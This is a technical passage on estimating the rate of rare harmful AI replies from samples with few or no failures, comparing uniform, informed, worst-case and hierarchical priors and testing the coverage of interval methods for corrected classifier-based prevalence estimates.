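A defender of the uniform prior can answer that it errs on the side of caution. If a company wants to claim that its model is safe, an upper limit that is too high means labelling some extra data, while one that is too low could mislead the model's users. This is a good argument for using the uniform prior to set an upper limit, but it doesn't extend to the posterior mean or to quantities for which a high value is reassuring.

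Tuyl's later work keeps the uniform prior as the default but limits its scope. For problems with several categories, Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, calls a rival "overall objective" prior inadequate when some counts are zero. But in the abstract of a 2016 talk (CARMA, 2016), he says that problems with many zero counts are different, and he proposes a method that allows for parameters that are practically zero. A company that tracks dozens of rare harms has many zero counts.

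### Using what is already known

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that an analyst with relevant knowledge should put it in the prior. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance given before an X-ray or scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Symmetric priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1 give limits anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%, so calling such a prior noninformative doesn't determine the limit.

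One suggested way to set the prior is to ask for its mean and one or two percentiles. In the example, the mean is 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and there is a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both statements. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

Gelman and colleagues show that a supposedly safe uniform prior can be badly misleading when the true effect is small. A published analysis of about 3,000 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, that result implies a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more girls. But the share of girls at birth is very stable, and most known factors shift it by half a point or less. With a prior that expects differences of about a tenth of a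 point, the estimate falls to 0.007 points. Although the sample was large for detecting a difference of 5 points, it was nearly useless for detecting one of a tenth of a point.

Turning knowledge into a prior distribution is harder than it looks. Winkler and colleagues' prior has the right mean but counts as only 28 patients, so the data from 167 real patients outweigh it and cut the estimated risk by a factor of seven. That is a large drop for such weak evidence, because even at the old agent's risk there was a 78% chance of seeing no reactions. A Beta(1, 665.7) prior has the same mean but would have given a posterior mean of 0.12%, more than five times as high. Before the data, its 95% upper limit was 0.45%, compared with 0.75% for Winkler and colleagues' prior, and few doctors could distinguish those limits by introspection.

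Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply such distributions. They conclude from the evidence that people judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. In its guidance, the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reports that analysts tend to underestimate their uncertainty and set unrealistically informative priors. It warns especially against priors that give zero probability to everything outside some range, because no amount of data can then move the estimate outside that range.

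Winkler and colleagues reply that a weak prior is also a judgement, and usually a worse one. They tried prior strengths from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, always with a mean of 0.15%, and the upper limit never exceeded 0.4%. Rough knowledge of the old agent's risk therefore narrows the range of answers considerably, even if nobody agrees on the exact prior. This works because the old agent's risk had been measured. For a kind of failure that has never been measured in any system, the expert has no comparable figure to start from.

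### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Reliability engineers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who can state one belief but not a whole distribution. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst answer.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses Sizewell B as its motivating example. Sizewell B is a British nuclear reactor whose emergency protection relies partly on software. The original requirement allowed the software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. There was no clear account of how confident anyone was in either number.

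Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the failure rate is above some value y, and is otherwise sure that it is at or below y. The worst prior puts all of the probability 1 − x at y itself and all of the doubt x at a failure rate of 100%. Its mean is

(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy.

Bishop and colleagues describe engineers who reason that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 lets them treat a rate below 1 in 1,000 as certain. With doubt x = 0.01 and claimed bound y = 0.00001, the formula gives a worst case of about 1 in 100, ten times the rate the engineers assumed. To support 1 in 1,000, they would need more than 99.9% confidence in the 1 in 100,000 bound. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of failure-free working.

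Data without failures quickly lower the worst-case mean because they rule out extreme prevalences. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its prevalence is at most 10 per 100,000. Before any data, the highest mean consistent with that belief is about 10%, which comes from placing the remaining 10% of the probability on a prevalence of 100%. A single conversation without a failure rules out that prevalence. After 1,000 such conversations, the worst prior instead places the remaining 10% at about 114 per 100,000, a prevalence at which 1,000 conversations would all be free of failures about a third of the time. The worst-case posterior mean is then about 14 per 100,000.

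Strigini and Povyakalo apply the same idea to a stated probability that the software is fault-free. If that probability is 50%, and a fleet of cars has run the software for a year without failure, the worst-case probability of another failure-free year is above 80%. If the stated probability is 90%, the worst-case probability is above 95%. These bounds hold however the remaining probability is spread over positive failure rates.

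With this method, a pessimistic prior can produce an optimistic conclusion, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out in a footnote. Suppose the prevalence is either zero or 10%, with even odds. After 1,000 clean conversations, the company can dismiss the 10% and be practically certain that the next 1,000 will be clean too. If the alternative to zero is 0.1% instead, the probability of another clean 1,000 is only about 83%, because 1,000 clean conversations are too few to rule out that rate. The prior that gives the most pessimistic result also depends on the quantity being estimated, so the company can't calculate the worst case for the next 1,000 conversations and then read an upper limit on the prevalence off the same posterior.

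A more basic objection is that the answer is conservative only if the stated belief is right. The company's worst-case mean is 14 per 100,000, far below the 50 that the Jeffreys prior gives, because the company claims to be 90% sure that the prevalence is at or below 10 per 100,000. If that claim was too optimistic, the result is too. Supporters can reply that one explicit claim is much easier to challenge than the whole shape of a prior distribution, and that even this much is hard to obtain, since Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to give one or two pairs of a bound and their confidence in it.

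The calculations above also assume that conversations are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) avoids this assumption by including doubt about independence in the assessment, and derives bounds for systems that have shown no failures in testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach by finding the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of Bayesian problems.

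### The prior on the false-positive rate

In the joint model, the classifier's false-positive rate, f, also needs a prior. At low prevalence, f is usually as close to zero as π is, so estimating f from a calibration set with few or no false positives raises the same problem as estimating π from few or no events.

Winkler and two colleagues came to the subject through this problem. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test's sensitivity was about 99.9%. The probability that Casey was ill depended almost entirely on the false-positive rate, f, and there had been no false positives in the roughly 13,000 earlier tests.

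"The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems" considers Casey, who has tested positive for a disorder, and estimates the test's false-positive rate, f, from data containing no false positives. If f is zero, as in the data, Casey certainly has the disorder. If f is 23 per 100,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, the probability that she is ill is only about 2%. A Beta(1, 999) prior for f, chosen after consulting medical experts, gives a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of illness. Using a high value for f looks cautious, but it makes the disorder look less likely. The paper concludes that it is better to be candid than conservative, using all the available knowledge and carrying the full distribution of f through the calculation.

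A company that measures harmful replies faces the same reversal. If it assumes a high false-positive rate f, it attributes more of the flags to error and its model looks safer. The uniform prior biases estimates upward, which is cautious for prevalence but incautious for f.

The next table shows how large the effect is in the running example, with 120 flags per 100,000 in deployment and 2 flags among 2,000 known non-failures. As in the earlier hand calculation, the sensitivity is fixed at 0.9 and the flagged rate at 0.12%. The strong prior is Beta(1, 9999), which has a mean of 1 in 10,000.

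| Prior on prevalence | Prior on false-positive rate | Median prevalence per 100,000 | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 45 | 2 to 110 |
| Uniform | Beta(1, 9999) | 109 | 66 to 128 |
| Beta(1, 9999) | Uniform | 7 | 0.3 to 36 |
| Beta(1, 9999) | Beta(1, 9999) | 34 | 2 to 101 |

A prior with a mean of 1 in 10,000 on the false-positive rate raises the estimate from 45 to 109. It adds 10,000 imaginary non-failures, one of them flagged, to the real calibration set. The combined data give a false-positive rate of about 25 per 100,000, which accounts for only about 25 of the 120 flags, so the rest count as real failures. Using the same prior on prevalence instead lowers the estimate to 7, and using it for both rates gives 34.

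All four rows have the same counts, but two of the intervals don't overlap. A company could use the second row to report that its model is certainly failing, or the third to report that it hardly ever fails.

Under a Beta(1, 9999) prior on f, a calibration set of 2,000 non-failures would contain two or more flags only about 3% of the time, so the company's calibration data cast doubt on the prior used in the second row. The company can't run a similar check on the prior for prevalence, because it has no sample of labelled deployment conversations in this version of the example.

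In larger joint models, priors can affect the result in more places, and a prior that looks weak can distort it indirectly. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an antibody survey in Melbourne.

### Priors learned from other categories and earlier months

A company usually tracks many categories of failure, and its existing measurements can supply the prior for a new category. A hierarchical model, like the earlier one for error rates, treats the categories' prevalences as draws from one shared distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Categories with plenty of evidence largely determine the distribution's shape, and it replaces the uniform prior for a category with little evidence.

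Suppose the company has measured ten kinds of harm on large expert samples, and their prevalences average 20 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 14. Beta(2, 9998) has that mean and standard deviation. Experts now look for an eleventh kind of harm in 1,000 random conversations and find none. With Beta(2, 9998) as the shared prior, the posterior mean is 18 per 100,000 and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 43. With a uniform prior the upper limit is 299, and the experts would have to read about 6,900 conversations in total without finding the harm to bring it down to 43.

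The gain from the shared prior depends on the eleventh kind of harm resembling the other ten. If the eleventh is something new, perhaps a side effect of the latest training run, the prior can hide a high failure rate. If a sample of 1,000 contains five failures, the observed rate is 500 per 100,000, but the shared prior gives a posterior mean of 64 per 100,000 and an upper limit of 108. This amounts to attributing most of the failures the experts found to chance. Strigini and Povyakalo raise the same concern about new software, because nobody can be certain that the current product isn't an anomaly compared with earlier ones.

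A mixture prior is a partial safeguard. The company could give 90% weight to Beta(2, 9998) and 10% to a uniform prior, in case the new category is unlike the rest. The data then update the weights as well as the distributions. Five failures in 1,000 are about 30 times as probable under the uniform prior as under the shared one, so the uniform prior's weight rises from 10% to 78% and the posterior mean becomes about 480 per 100,000, close to the observed 500. If there are no failures, the uniform prior's weight falls to almost zero and the mean is 18, as before. The post *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures* cites a theorem on how the weights reduce the conflict between prior and data. But the mixture changes the estimate substantially only when the data are far from what the shared prior predicts. Two failures in 1,000, ten times the average rate for the other categories, would give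 a mean of only 38, because that result is still more probable under the shared prior than under the uniform one.

Using data from an earlier period as the prior can cause the same problem. Suppose experts found 10 failures in 50,000 random conversations last quarter, which gives a posterior mean of 22 per 100,000 under a uniform prior. An update to the model then raises the true rate to 200 per 100,000, and this month's sample of 1,000 contains two failures. If last quarter's posterior serves as this month's prior, the new estimate is only 25 per 100,000. It barely reflects the tenfold rise because the old sample is 50 times as large as the new one.

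Before combining the periods, the company should check how surprising the new count is. Last quarter's posterior gives only about a 2% chance of two or more failures in 1,000, which is a reason to look further. The company can also discount the old evidence by counting each old conversation as, say, a tenth of a new one, which would make the estimate 67. That fraction is a judgement about how much the system has changed, and with so few failures the counts alone can't determine it.

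A company can't treat its old model's posterior as a cautious prior for a new model, even if it is sure the new model is better. As Strigini and Povyakalo explain in their footnote, a few conversations without a failure remove the probability on high failure rates, which makes the forecast too optimistic. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the record of earlier similar systems within the worst-case framework.

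If most categories have no failures, there is little evidence about the spread of the shared distribution, so the answer depends on the prior for that spread. A common shortcut when combining studies is to treat each result as normally distributed. Vázquez, Moreno and colleagues warn in *Bayesian robustness in meta-analysis for studies with zero responses* that this can give very poor results when events are rare, and they model the counts directly as binomial.

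### Reporting an estimate that depends on the prior

Readers cannot tell from a single posterior interval how much of it came from the prior. The simplest remedy is to publish the estimate under several priors, as in the four-row table for the running example. These should include a weak prior and an informed one for both prevalence and the false-positive rate, and the company should choose them before seeing the results. Hamra, MacLehose and Cole (2013) propose using weakly informative priors to measure how much an estimate from sparse data depends on assumptions.

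Readers also need to see the prior next to the posterior. "9 per 100,000, based on 1,000 expert-reviewed conversations" sounds like a measurement, but under the Beta(1, 9999) prior the estimate was already 10 per 100,000 before anyone read a conversation. Under the FAO guidance, analysts should carefully document how they chose their priors. The same applies to figures that don't look Bayesian, such as the smoothed rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) calculate with a formula identical to the Jeffreys posterior mean.

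Gelman and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior alone and checking whether the results look plausible. This makes a prior easier for non-specialists to judge. For a sample of 1,000 conversations, the uniform prior makes every number of failures from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, while the Beta(1, 9999) prior gives a 91% chance of no failures. Someone who knows the product can see that the first forecast is absurd and decide whether the second is too confident.

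The report should also state how much data would make the priors agree. For the two weak priors, this depends on the number of failures, k, because the ratio of their posterior means is very nearly (k + 1)/(k + ½). The means agree to within about 10% once the experts have found five failures, which takes about 23,000 random conversations at a rate of 22 per 100,000, and to within 1% after about 50 failures. The Beta(1, 9999) prior differs from the uniform one by adding about 10,000 imaginary conversations without failures, so agreement between these two depends on the sample size. Their posterior means come within 10% of each other after about 90,000 conversations, however many failures these contain.

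Different priors may lead to the same decision even while their limits still differ. Suppose the company will release a feature only if the one-sided 95% limit is at most 20 per 100,000, and the experts keep finding no failures. The limit falls to 20 after about 5,000 conversations under the Beta(1, 9999) prior, 9,600 under the Jeffreys prior and 15,000 under the uniform prior. The decision therefore depends on the prior only between about 5,000 and 15,000 conversations, since all three priors rule out release below that range and allow it above.

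Longford (2009) suggests a way to put that choice to an expert when every outcome in a sample is zero. The analyst finds the borderline priors, at which the decision would change, and asks the expert whether they are plausible, instead of asking for a full prior. With 1,000 failure-free conversations and a limit of 20 per 100,000, the borderline prior of the form Beta(1, b) has b of about 14,000 and a mean of about 7 per 100,000. The expert then only has to judge whether the company knew as much before the review as it would have learned from reading 14,000 conversations and finding one failure.

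## Coverage tests on simulated and labelled data

An interval may miss the true prevalence too often, whatever prior or formula is used, and an analyst cannot tell this from a single data set. Researchers therefore test coverage on simulated data sets with a known prevalence or on labelled data. With labelled data, they draw test samples, hide the labels from the method and compare its interval with the true share of positives.

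A coverage test has sampling error too. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulated data sets and about 7 points with ten. The result also depends on which true prevalences the researchers choose, and most of the tests below include few or none near zero.

### Proportions observed without a classifier

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces evalstats, a statistics package for small tests of AI systems, and compares eleven 95% intervals for a simple pass rate. The simulations use twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, samples of up to 100 cases and 2,000 repetitions. Another test draws small samples from real benchmark results and treats the score on the whole benchmark as the true value.

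| Method | Mean coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Mean width, simulated | Mean coverage, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 | 91.0% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 | 90.6% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 | 97.5% |

The minimum of 16.6% probably comes from samples of ten at a pass rate of 2% or 98%. All ten results are the same with probability 0.98^10, or 82%, so the bootstrap can cover the true rate at most about 18% of the time. The difference between 18% and 16.6% is within the noise of the simulation. With samples of 15, the limit would be 26%. The Bayesian bootstrap's minimum of 15.2% fits the same setting, because its interval also misses in the 1.5% of samples where exactly two of the ten results differ from the other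 eight.

The bootstrap's mean coverage rises from 69% with 15 cases to 91% with 100. At a pass rate of 2%, however, a sample of 100 has no passes 13% of the time, so coverage is only about 87%.

The Wilson interval's minimum coverage looks good partly because of the pass rates chosen. Its coverage drops sharply when the expected number of events is just under 0.1765, as an earlier section explained, and none of the simulated settings seems to fall there. In samples of 15, a pass rate of 2% gives 0.3 expected events, but at a pass rate of 1.1% the interval would cover the truth only 85% of the time. The lowest pass rate in the simulations is also about 90 times the failure rate in the running example, 22 per 100,000. The test on real benchmarks left out the only combination of model and benchmark with accuracy near zero.

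The evalstats simulations also rank intervals by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if it misses the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. The mean score is 0.436 for the bootstrap, 0.244 for Wilson and 0.239 for Jeffreys (lower is better). This ranking reverses for very small prevalences. If 100 conversations contain no failures and the true prevalence is 50 per 100,000, the Wald interval of 0 to 0 misses the true value but scores only 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02. The Wilson interval of 0 to 0.037 contains the true value but scores 0.037. A company that cares about the difference between 0 and 50 per 100,000 should therefore look at coverage, or calculate the score on a logarithmic scale with a small constant added.

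Comparing two versions of a system on the same cases requires an interval for the difference between two rates. None of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage on such paired yes-or-no data, even with 100 cases. The narrowest interval with good average coverage had only 80% coverage in its worst setting, so evalstats uses the Bonett-Price interval, whose coverage never fell below 90%.

### Average coverage and coverage at one prevalence

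As an earlier section noted, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed 95% coverage on average over true values drawn from its prior. This is because the interval contains 95% of the posterior probability whatever data y appear, so averaging over all possible data gives

∫ C(π)·p(π) dπ = Σ_y P(y)·P(π lies in the interval | y) = 0.95,

where p(π) is the prior density and C(π) is the coverage when the true prevalence is π. The equation fixes the average of C(π) but not its value at any particular prevalence.

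The next table gives C(π) for three central 95% credible intervals, calculated for the running example, not taken from a published study. Two use an expert sample of 1,000 conversations. The other uses the joint model with uniform priors and 2,000 known non-failures, and its coverage is calculated for a true false-positive rate of 0.1%. For simplicity, this calculation fixes the sensitivity at 0.9 and assumes a deployment sample so large that the flagged rate has no sampling error.

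| True prevalence per 100,000 | Expert sample, uniform prior | Expert sample, Jeffreys prior | Classifier and calibration set, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 99% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 22 | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

When the true prevalence is 22 per 100,000, the uniform prior's interval from the expert sample contains it only if the sample has no failures, which happens 80% of the time. With one failure, the interval starts at 24 per 100,000. The joint model's interval always contains 22 per 100,000, because the calibration set leaves a wide range of possible prevalences. When the true prevalence is 5 per 100,000, the joint model's interval misses it whenever the calibration set contains no false positives, because the interval then starts at about 9 per 100,000.

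These misses at very low prevalences occur because the interval's lower limit is above the true value. An interval from zero to the 95th percentile of the same posterior always or almost always covers the true prevalence in the rows above 1,000. It is the safer choice if the company mainly wants to know how high its prevalence could be.

A coverage test that averages over prevalences from 0 to 1 barely detects poor coverage near zero. If the true prevalence is drawn uniformly from that range, only about one draw in 1,000 is below 100 per 100,000. An interval method could miss every true prevalence below 1% and still average 95% coverage if it contained the true value 96% of the time at higher prevalences.

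Replacing the uniform prior with one concentrated near zero averages coverage over the right region, but the guarantee then holds only for true values that the prior makes likely. For example, the company built a Beta(2, 9998) prior from ten other kinds of harm, and its intervals have 95% coverage when averaged over that prior. But if the true prevalence of the new harm is 200 per 100,000, the interval from 1,000 conversations contains it in fewer than one sample in 100,000. Testing credible intervals only on values drawn from their own prior can confirm that the software works, but not that the prior is suitable.

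### How frequentist intervals handle the classifier's errors

Several groups have developed confidence intervals for the corrected estimate that stay wide when the calibration set has no false positives. Lang and Reiczigel (2014), in *Confidence limits for prevalence of disease adjusted for estimated sensitivity and specificity*, do this by adding one imaginary flagged case and one imaginary unflagged case to each class of the calibration set, and about two of each to the deployment sample. They then calculate the corrected estimate from the enlarged counts, shift it slightly and apply a normal approximation. The added calibration cases give the same estimated rates as the posterior mean under a uniform prior, so with no flags among 2,000 non-failures, the estimated false-positive rate is 1/2002 instead of zero.

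*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) uses a method called melding. For a count of x in n cases, the method uses two distributions, Beta(x, n − x + 1) and Beta(x + 1, n − x), which also give the lower and upper limits of the Clopper–Pearson interval. To find the lower limit for the prevalence, it repeatedly draws a flagged rate from its lower distribution and both error rates from their upper ones, calculates the corrected estimate each time and takes the 2.5th percentile. For the upper limit, it swaps the distributions and takes the 97.5th percentile. The method resembles a Bayesian simulation that adds one imaginary case wherever doing so makes the limit more cautious.

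Cai and colleagues build an exact interval by test inversion, in five steps.

1. Calculate 99.9% intervals for the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.
2. Choose a candidate prevalence and list a fine grid of combinations of the three rates that lie inside those intervals and imply that prevalence.
3. For each combination, simulate many data sets and find how often the estimate lies at least as far from the candidate, in standard errors, as the real estimate does. That share is a p-value.
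4. Keep the largest p-value on the grid, which belongs to the combination that is kindest to the candidate.
5. Include the candidate in the interval if this p-value is at least 0.047. The remaining 0.003 allows for the chance that one of the three initial intervals is wrong.

Computing one interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer. A proposed hybrid bootstrap is meant to save time by fixing the sensitivity at its observed value and searching only over the other rates.

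The differences are clearest in the invented case where the company's classifier flagged 120 of 100,000 deployment conversations and none of the 2,000 known non-failures. The figures below are approximate and calculated from those counts.

| Method | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 110 to 160 |
| Simple bootstrap | 110 to 160 |
| Melding | 0 to 160 |
| Projection | 0 to 180 |
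| Lang–Reiczigel | 0 to 190 |
| Joint model, uniform priors, central interval | 12 to 145 |

Only the delta method and simple bootstrap intervals exclude a true prevalence of 22 per 100,000. Five of the six upper limits lie between 145 and 180, so the lower limits vary much more between methods than the upper limits do.

### Simulations of the corrected estimate

Bayer and colleagues compared melding with the Lang–Reiczigel interval in simulated surveys of 100 people. The calibration set had 60 infected and 300 uninfected people, the true prevalence ranged from 0.5% to 2%, and both sensitivity and specificity ranged from 75% to 100%. They simulated each setting 10,000 times. Both methods had about 95% coverage when specificity was below 100%, with melding somewhat more conservative, and both had coverage above 95% when it was 100%.

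A 95% interval should lie entirely above the true value at most 2.5% of the time. Melding stayed within that rate, but the Lang–Reiczigel interval generally exceeded it. Intervals entirely below the true value were about equally common with both methods. Melding is therefore the better choice for an investigator who wants to claim that a failure exists at all, because that claim depends on a reliable lower limit.

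This test reaches very low expected counts, since a survey of 100 people at 0.5% prevalence includes 0.5 infected people on average. But good coverage is easy to achieve in such a small survey. If specificity is 95% and sensitivity is 90%, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3 percentage points. The interval then extends about 6 points above the estimate, so it almost always contains the true prevalence of 0.5%.

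Cai and colleagues simulated surveys of 3,330 people, modelled on the one in Santa Clara County, with a test sensitivity of 83% and a calibration set of 157 infected and 371 uninfected people. The next table shows coverage at a prevalence of 1.2%, based on 1,000 simulated surveys for each specificity.

| True specificity | Delta method | Simple bootstrap | Exact method | Hybrid bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
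| 97.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 99.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| 99.6% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| 99.8% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 98.2% | 97.5% |

Coverage of the simple methods is worst when the test is nearly perfect, again because some calibration sets contain no false positives. At a specificity of 99.6%, about 23% of sets contain none. Roughly half of the delta method's intervals from those sets start above 1.2%. These intervals come from 11 of every 100 surveys, almost exactly the share in which the method missed the true prevalence. If specificity really is 100%, a calibration set without false positives gives the correct specificity, and the problem disappears.

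The exact method's intervals were only slightly wider. At a specificity of 99.6%, their average width was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the delta method and 1.6 for the bootstrap.

Some shortcuts that treat an unknown as known had much lower coverage than the simple methods. When Cai and colleagues fixed the flagged rate at its observed value instead of fixing the sensitivity, coverage at 100% specificity fell to 76.8%, and fixing both lowered it to 45.9%. With the flagged rate fixed, the true prevalence may require a sensitivity above 100%, in which case the method excludes it.

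With 3,324 uninfected people in the calibration set, the delta method and the bootstrap had between 93.6% and 97.0% coverage at every specificity. The exact method had 93.2% coverage at 100% specificity, more than two standard errors below its guaranteed 95%. The shortfall may be due to chance, or to errors from the finite grid and the simulated p-values, which the guarantee does not account for.

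Cai and colleagues also tried prevalences of 0.4%, 5% and 10%. At 10% most of the intervals covered well, but at 5% the bootstrap's coverage still fell to about 90% for some specificities. At 0.4%, only the exact method and the hybrid bootstrap with fixed sensitivity were satisfactory. Even at that prevalence, a survey of 3,330 people includes about 13 who are infected, so this design tests uncertainty about false positives more than a shortage of true cases. With a specificity of 99.6%, the survey's false-positive rate equals the prevalence. A company with 100,000 conversations and a failure rate of 22 per 100,000 has a similar number of true cases, about 22, but its false-positive rate is more than four times the prevalence.

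### Samples with unequal weights

Measuring prevalence among views gives some cases far more weight than others, and so does adjusting a survey sample to match a population. The effective number of cases can then be much smaller than the number collected.

In a second set of simulations, Cai and colleagues gave each of the 3,330 people the weight that the Santa Clara investigators had calculated. Half of the weights lay between 0.22 and 1.11. With 371 uninfected people in the calibration set, coverage of the simple bootstrap fell from 86% at a specificity of 97% to 50% at 100%. The delta method's coverage was still about 95% at a specificity of 99.2%, then fell to 78%. The hybrid bootstrap did best, but its coverage also fell, to 86% at 100% specificity. The estimates varied more with individual weights than in a simpler design with six weighted groups, but the bootstrap's intervals were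 almost the same width, which suggests that the bootstrap did not allow for the extra variation.

Bayer and colleagues tested intervals for weighted surveys under harsher conditions. They simulated 8,000 people with individual weights, or 50 groups of 200, at prevalences of 0.5% and 5%. They first assumed a perfect test, to isolate the effect of the weights. In the 50-group design at 0.5% prevalence, two established intervals had coverage below 60% when the infected people were concentrated in the highest-weighted groups and the standard deviation of the weights was more than four times their mean. In such cases, most samples include few of the people who account for most of the prevalence.

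The proposed interval kept at least 95% coverage throughout. Its upper limit adds one imaginary positive case with the largest weight in the sample, because an unseen case of that weight could change the estimate the most. When the weights varied greatly, this often made the interval two or three times as wide as the others. A platform that measures prevalence by views faces the same trade-off between coverage and width if a few very popular items could break its rules.

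They then added an imperfect test with 95% sensitivity and 80% to 100% specificity, calibrated on 60 infected and 300 uninfected people. The melded intervals were conservative in most settings, with coverage often near 100%, and some were 12 percentage points wide. An interval that ignored the test's errors had about 0% coverage whenever specificity was below 100%. With 8,000 people, that interval is narrow and centred on the share of people who test positive, which is above 10% when specificity is 90% and prevalence is 0.5%.

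### Tests that leave out low prevalences

Flor and colleagues (2020) compared Bayesian and frequentist intervals for misclassified data, drawing the true prevalence uniformly from 0 to 1. Only about one draw in 100 is below 1%, and about one in 4,500 is below 22 per 100,000. High average coverage in such a test supports using an interval when the prevalence could be anything, for instance in a survey of an unfamiliar animal disease. It provides almost no evidence about failures that occur only when the prevalence is near zero.

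In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated language models as judges at prevalences from 10% to 90%. Each data set had 2,000 cases, with human labels for a random subset of about 20, 100 or 200, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The intervals were meant to contain the true prevalence 90% of the time. Those for the uncorrected estimate did so far less often, while those for the corrected estimate tended to do so more often, especially with few labels.

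The excess coverage comes from wide intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Se − f was only 0.2, and dividing by it made the corrected estimate's intervals roughly ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives. In another test, on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected estimate had 100% coverage, but its intervals were between 0.76 and 0.96 wide. Intervals that wide contain at least three quarters of the possible values, so they can hardly miss the true one.

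The best alternatives were the joint model's maximum likelihood estimate and two refinements of prediction-powered inference. On the chatbot preferences, their intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with coverage close to 90%. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference also has a smaller variance in large samples than the corrected estimate unless the judge is perfect.

The proof assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the same population, which makes it hard to apply to rare failures. The company's calibration set violates this assumption because it is enriched with failures. A random calibration set of 200 labels would contain no failures 96% of the time at a rate of 22 per 100,000. The refined estimators use the labels to estimate how often flagged and unflagged cases are failures. If no labelled case is a failure, they set both shares to zero and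 return an estimate of exactly zero with no estimated variance, whatever the judge flagged. The resulting interval has zero width, the same problem that makes the Wald method fail.

The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels before it corrects for a judge's errors. That minimum is reasonable for pass rates near one half, but at a failure rate of 22 per 100,000, 15 labels would contain no failures 99.7% of the time.

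### Benchmarks for quantification methods

Machine-learning researchers usually test prevalence estimators on labelled data sets. They build many test samples with different shares of positives, so that the prevalence differs from that in the classifier's calibration set. Measured coverage depends on whether they compare each interval with the share of positives in the test sample or with the prevalence in the population behind it.

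Keith and O'Connor (2018) presented a Bayesian approach in *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence*. Tasche objected that they had built prediction intervals for the sample share, not confidence intervals for the population prevalence.

Near zero, measured coverage can depend on whether the interval is checked against the sample share or the population prevalence. If experts label all 1,000 conversations in a sample and find no failures, an interval of 0 to 0 is correct for the sample share. But if the population prevalence is 22 per 100,000, the sample share can never equal it, because the share can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on per 100,000. Zero-width intervals at the sample share would therefore have 100% coverage of the sample share and 0% coverage of the population prevalence.

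Tasche's simulations suggested that bootstrap intervals could be narrow enough and reliable. Ziegler and Czyż later reported that credible intervals from their joint model were narrower than bootstrap ones without losing coverage. Igiraneza and colleagues compared intervals from their binned model, Precise Quantifier, and eleven other methods.

The protocol draws ten test samples at each of 101 equally spaced prevalences from 0 to 1, which gives 1,010 intervals per setting. These are 90% intervals, and the reported coverage is the average over all of them. The simulations use Tasche's design, in which the classifier's input is one number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes. Its mean is 0 for negatives and varies from 0.5 to 2.5 for positives. The tests also use several labelled collections.

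| Data | Calibration cases | Share positive in calibration set | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores | 250 to 4,000 | 50% | 250 to 4,000 cases each |
| HIV sequences, resistant or not to one of two antibodies | 250 | 46% to 48% | 250 cases each |
| Product and film reviews, three collections | 250 | 50% | 250 or 1,000 cases each |
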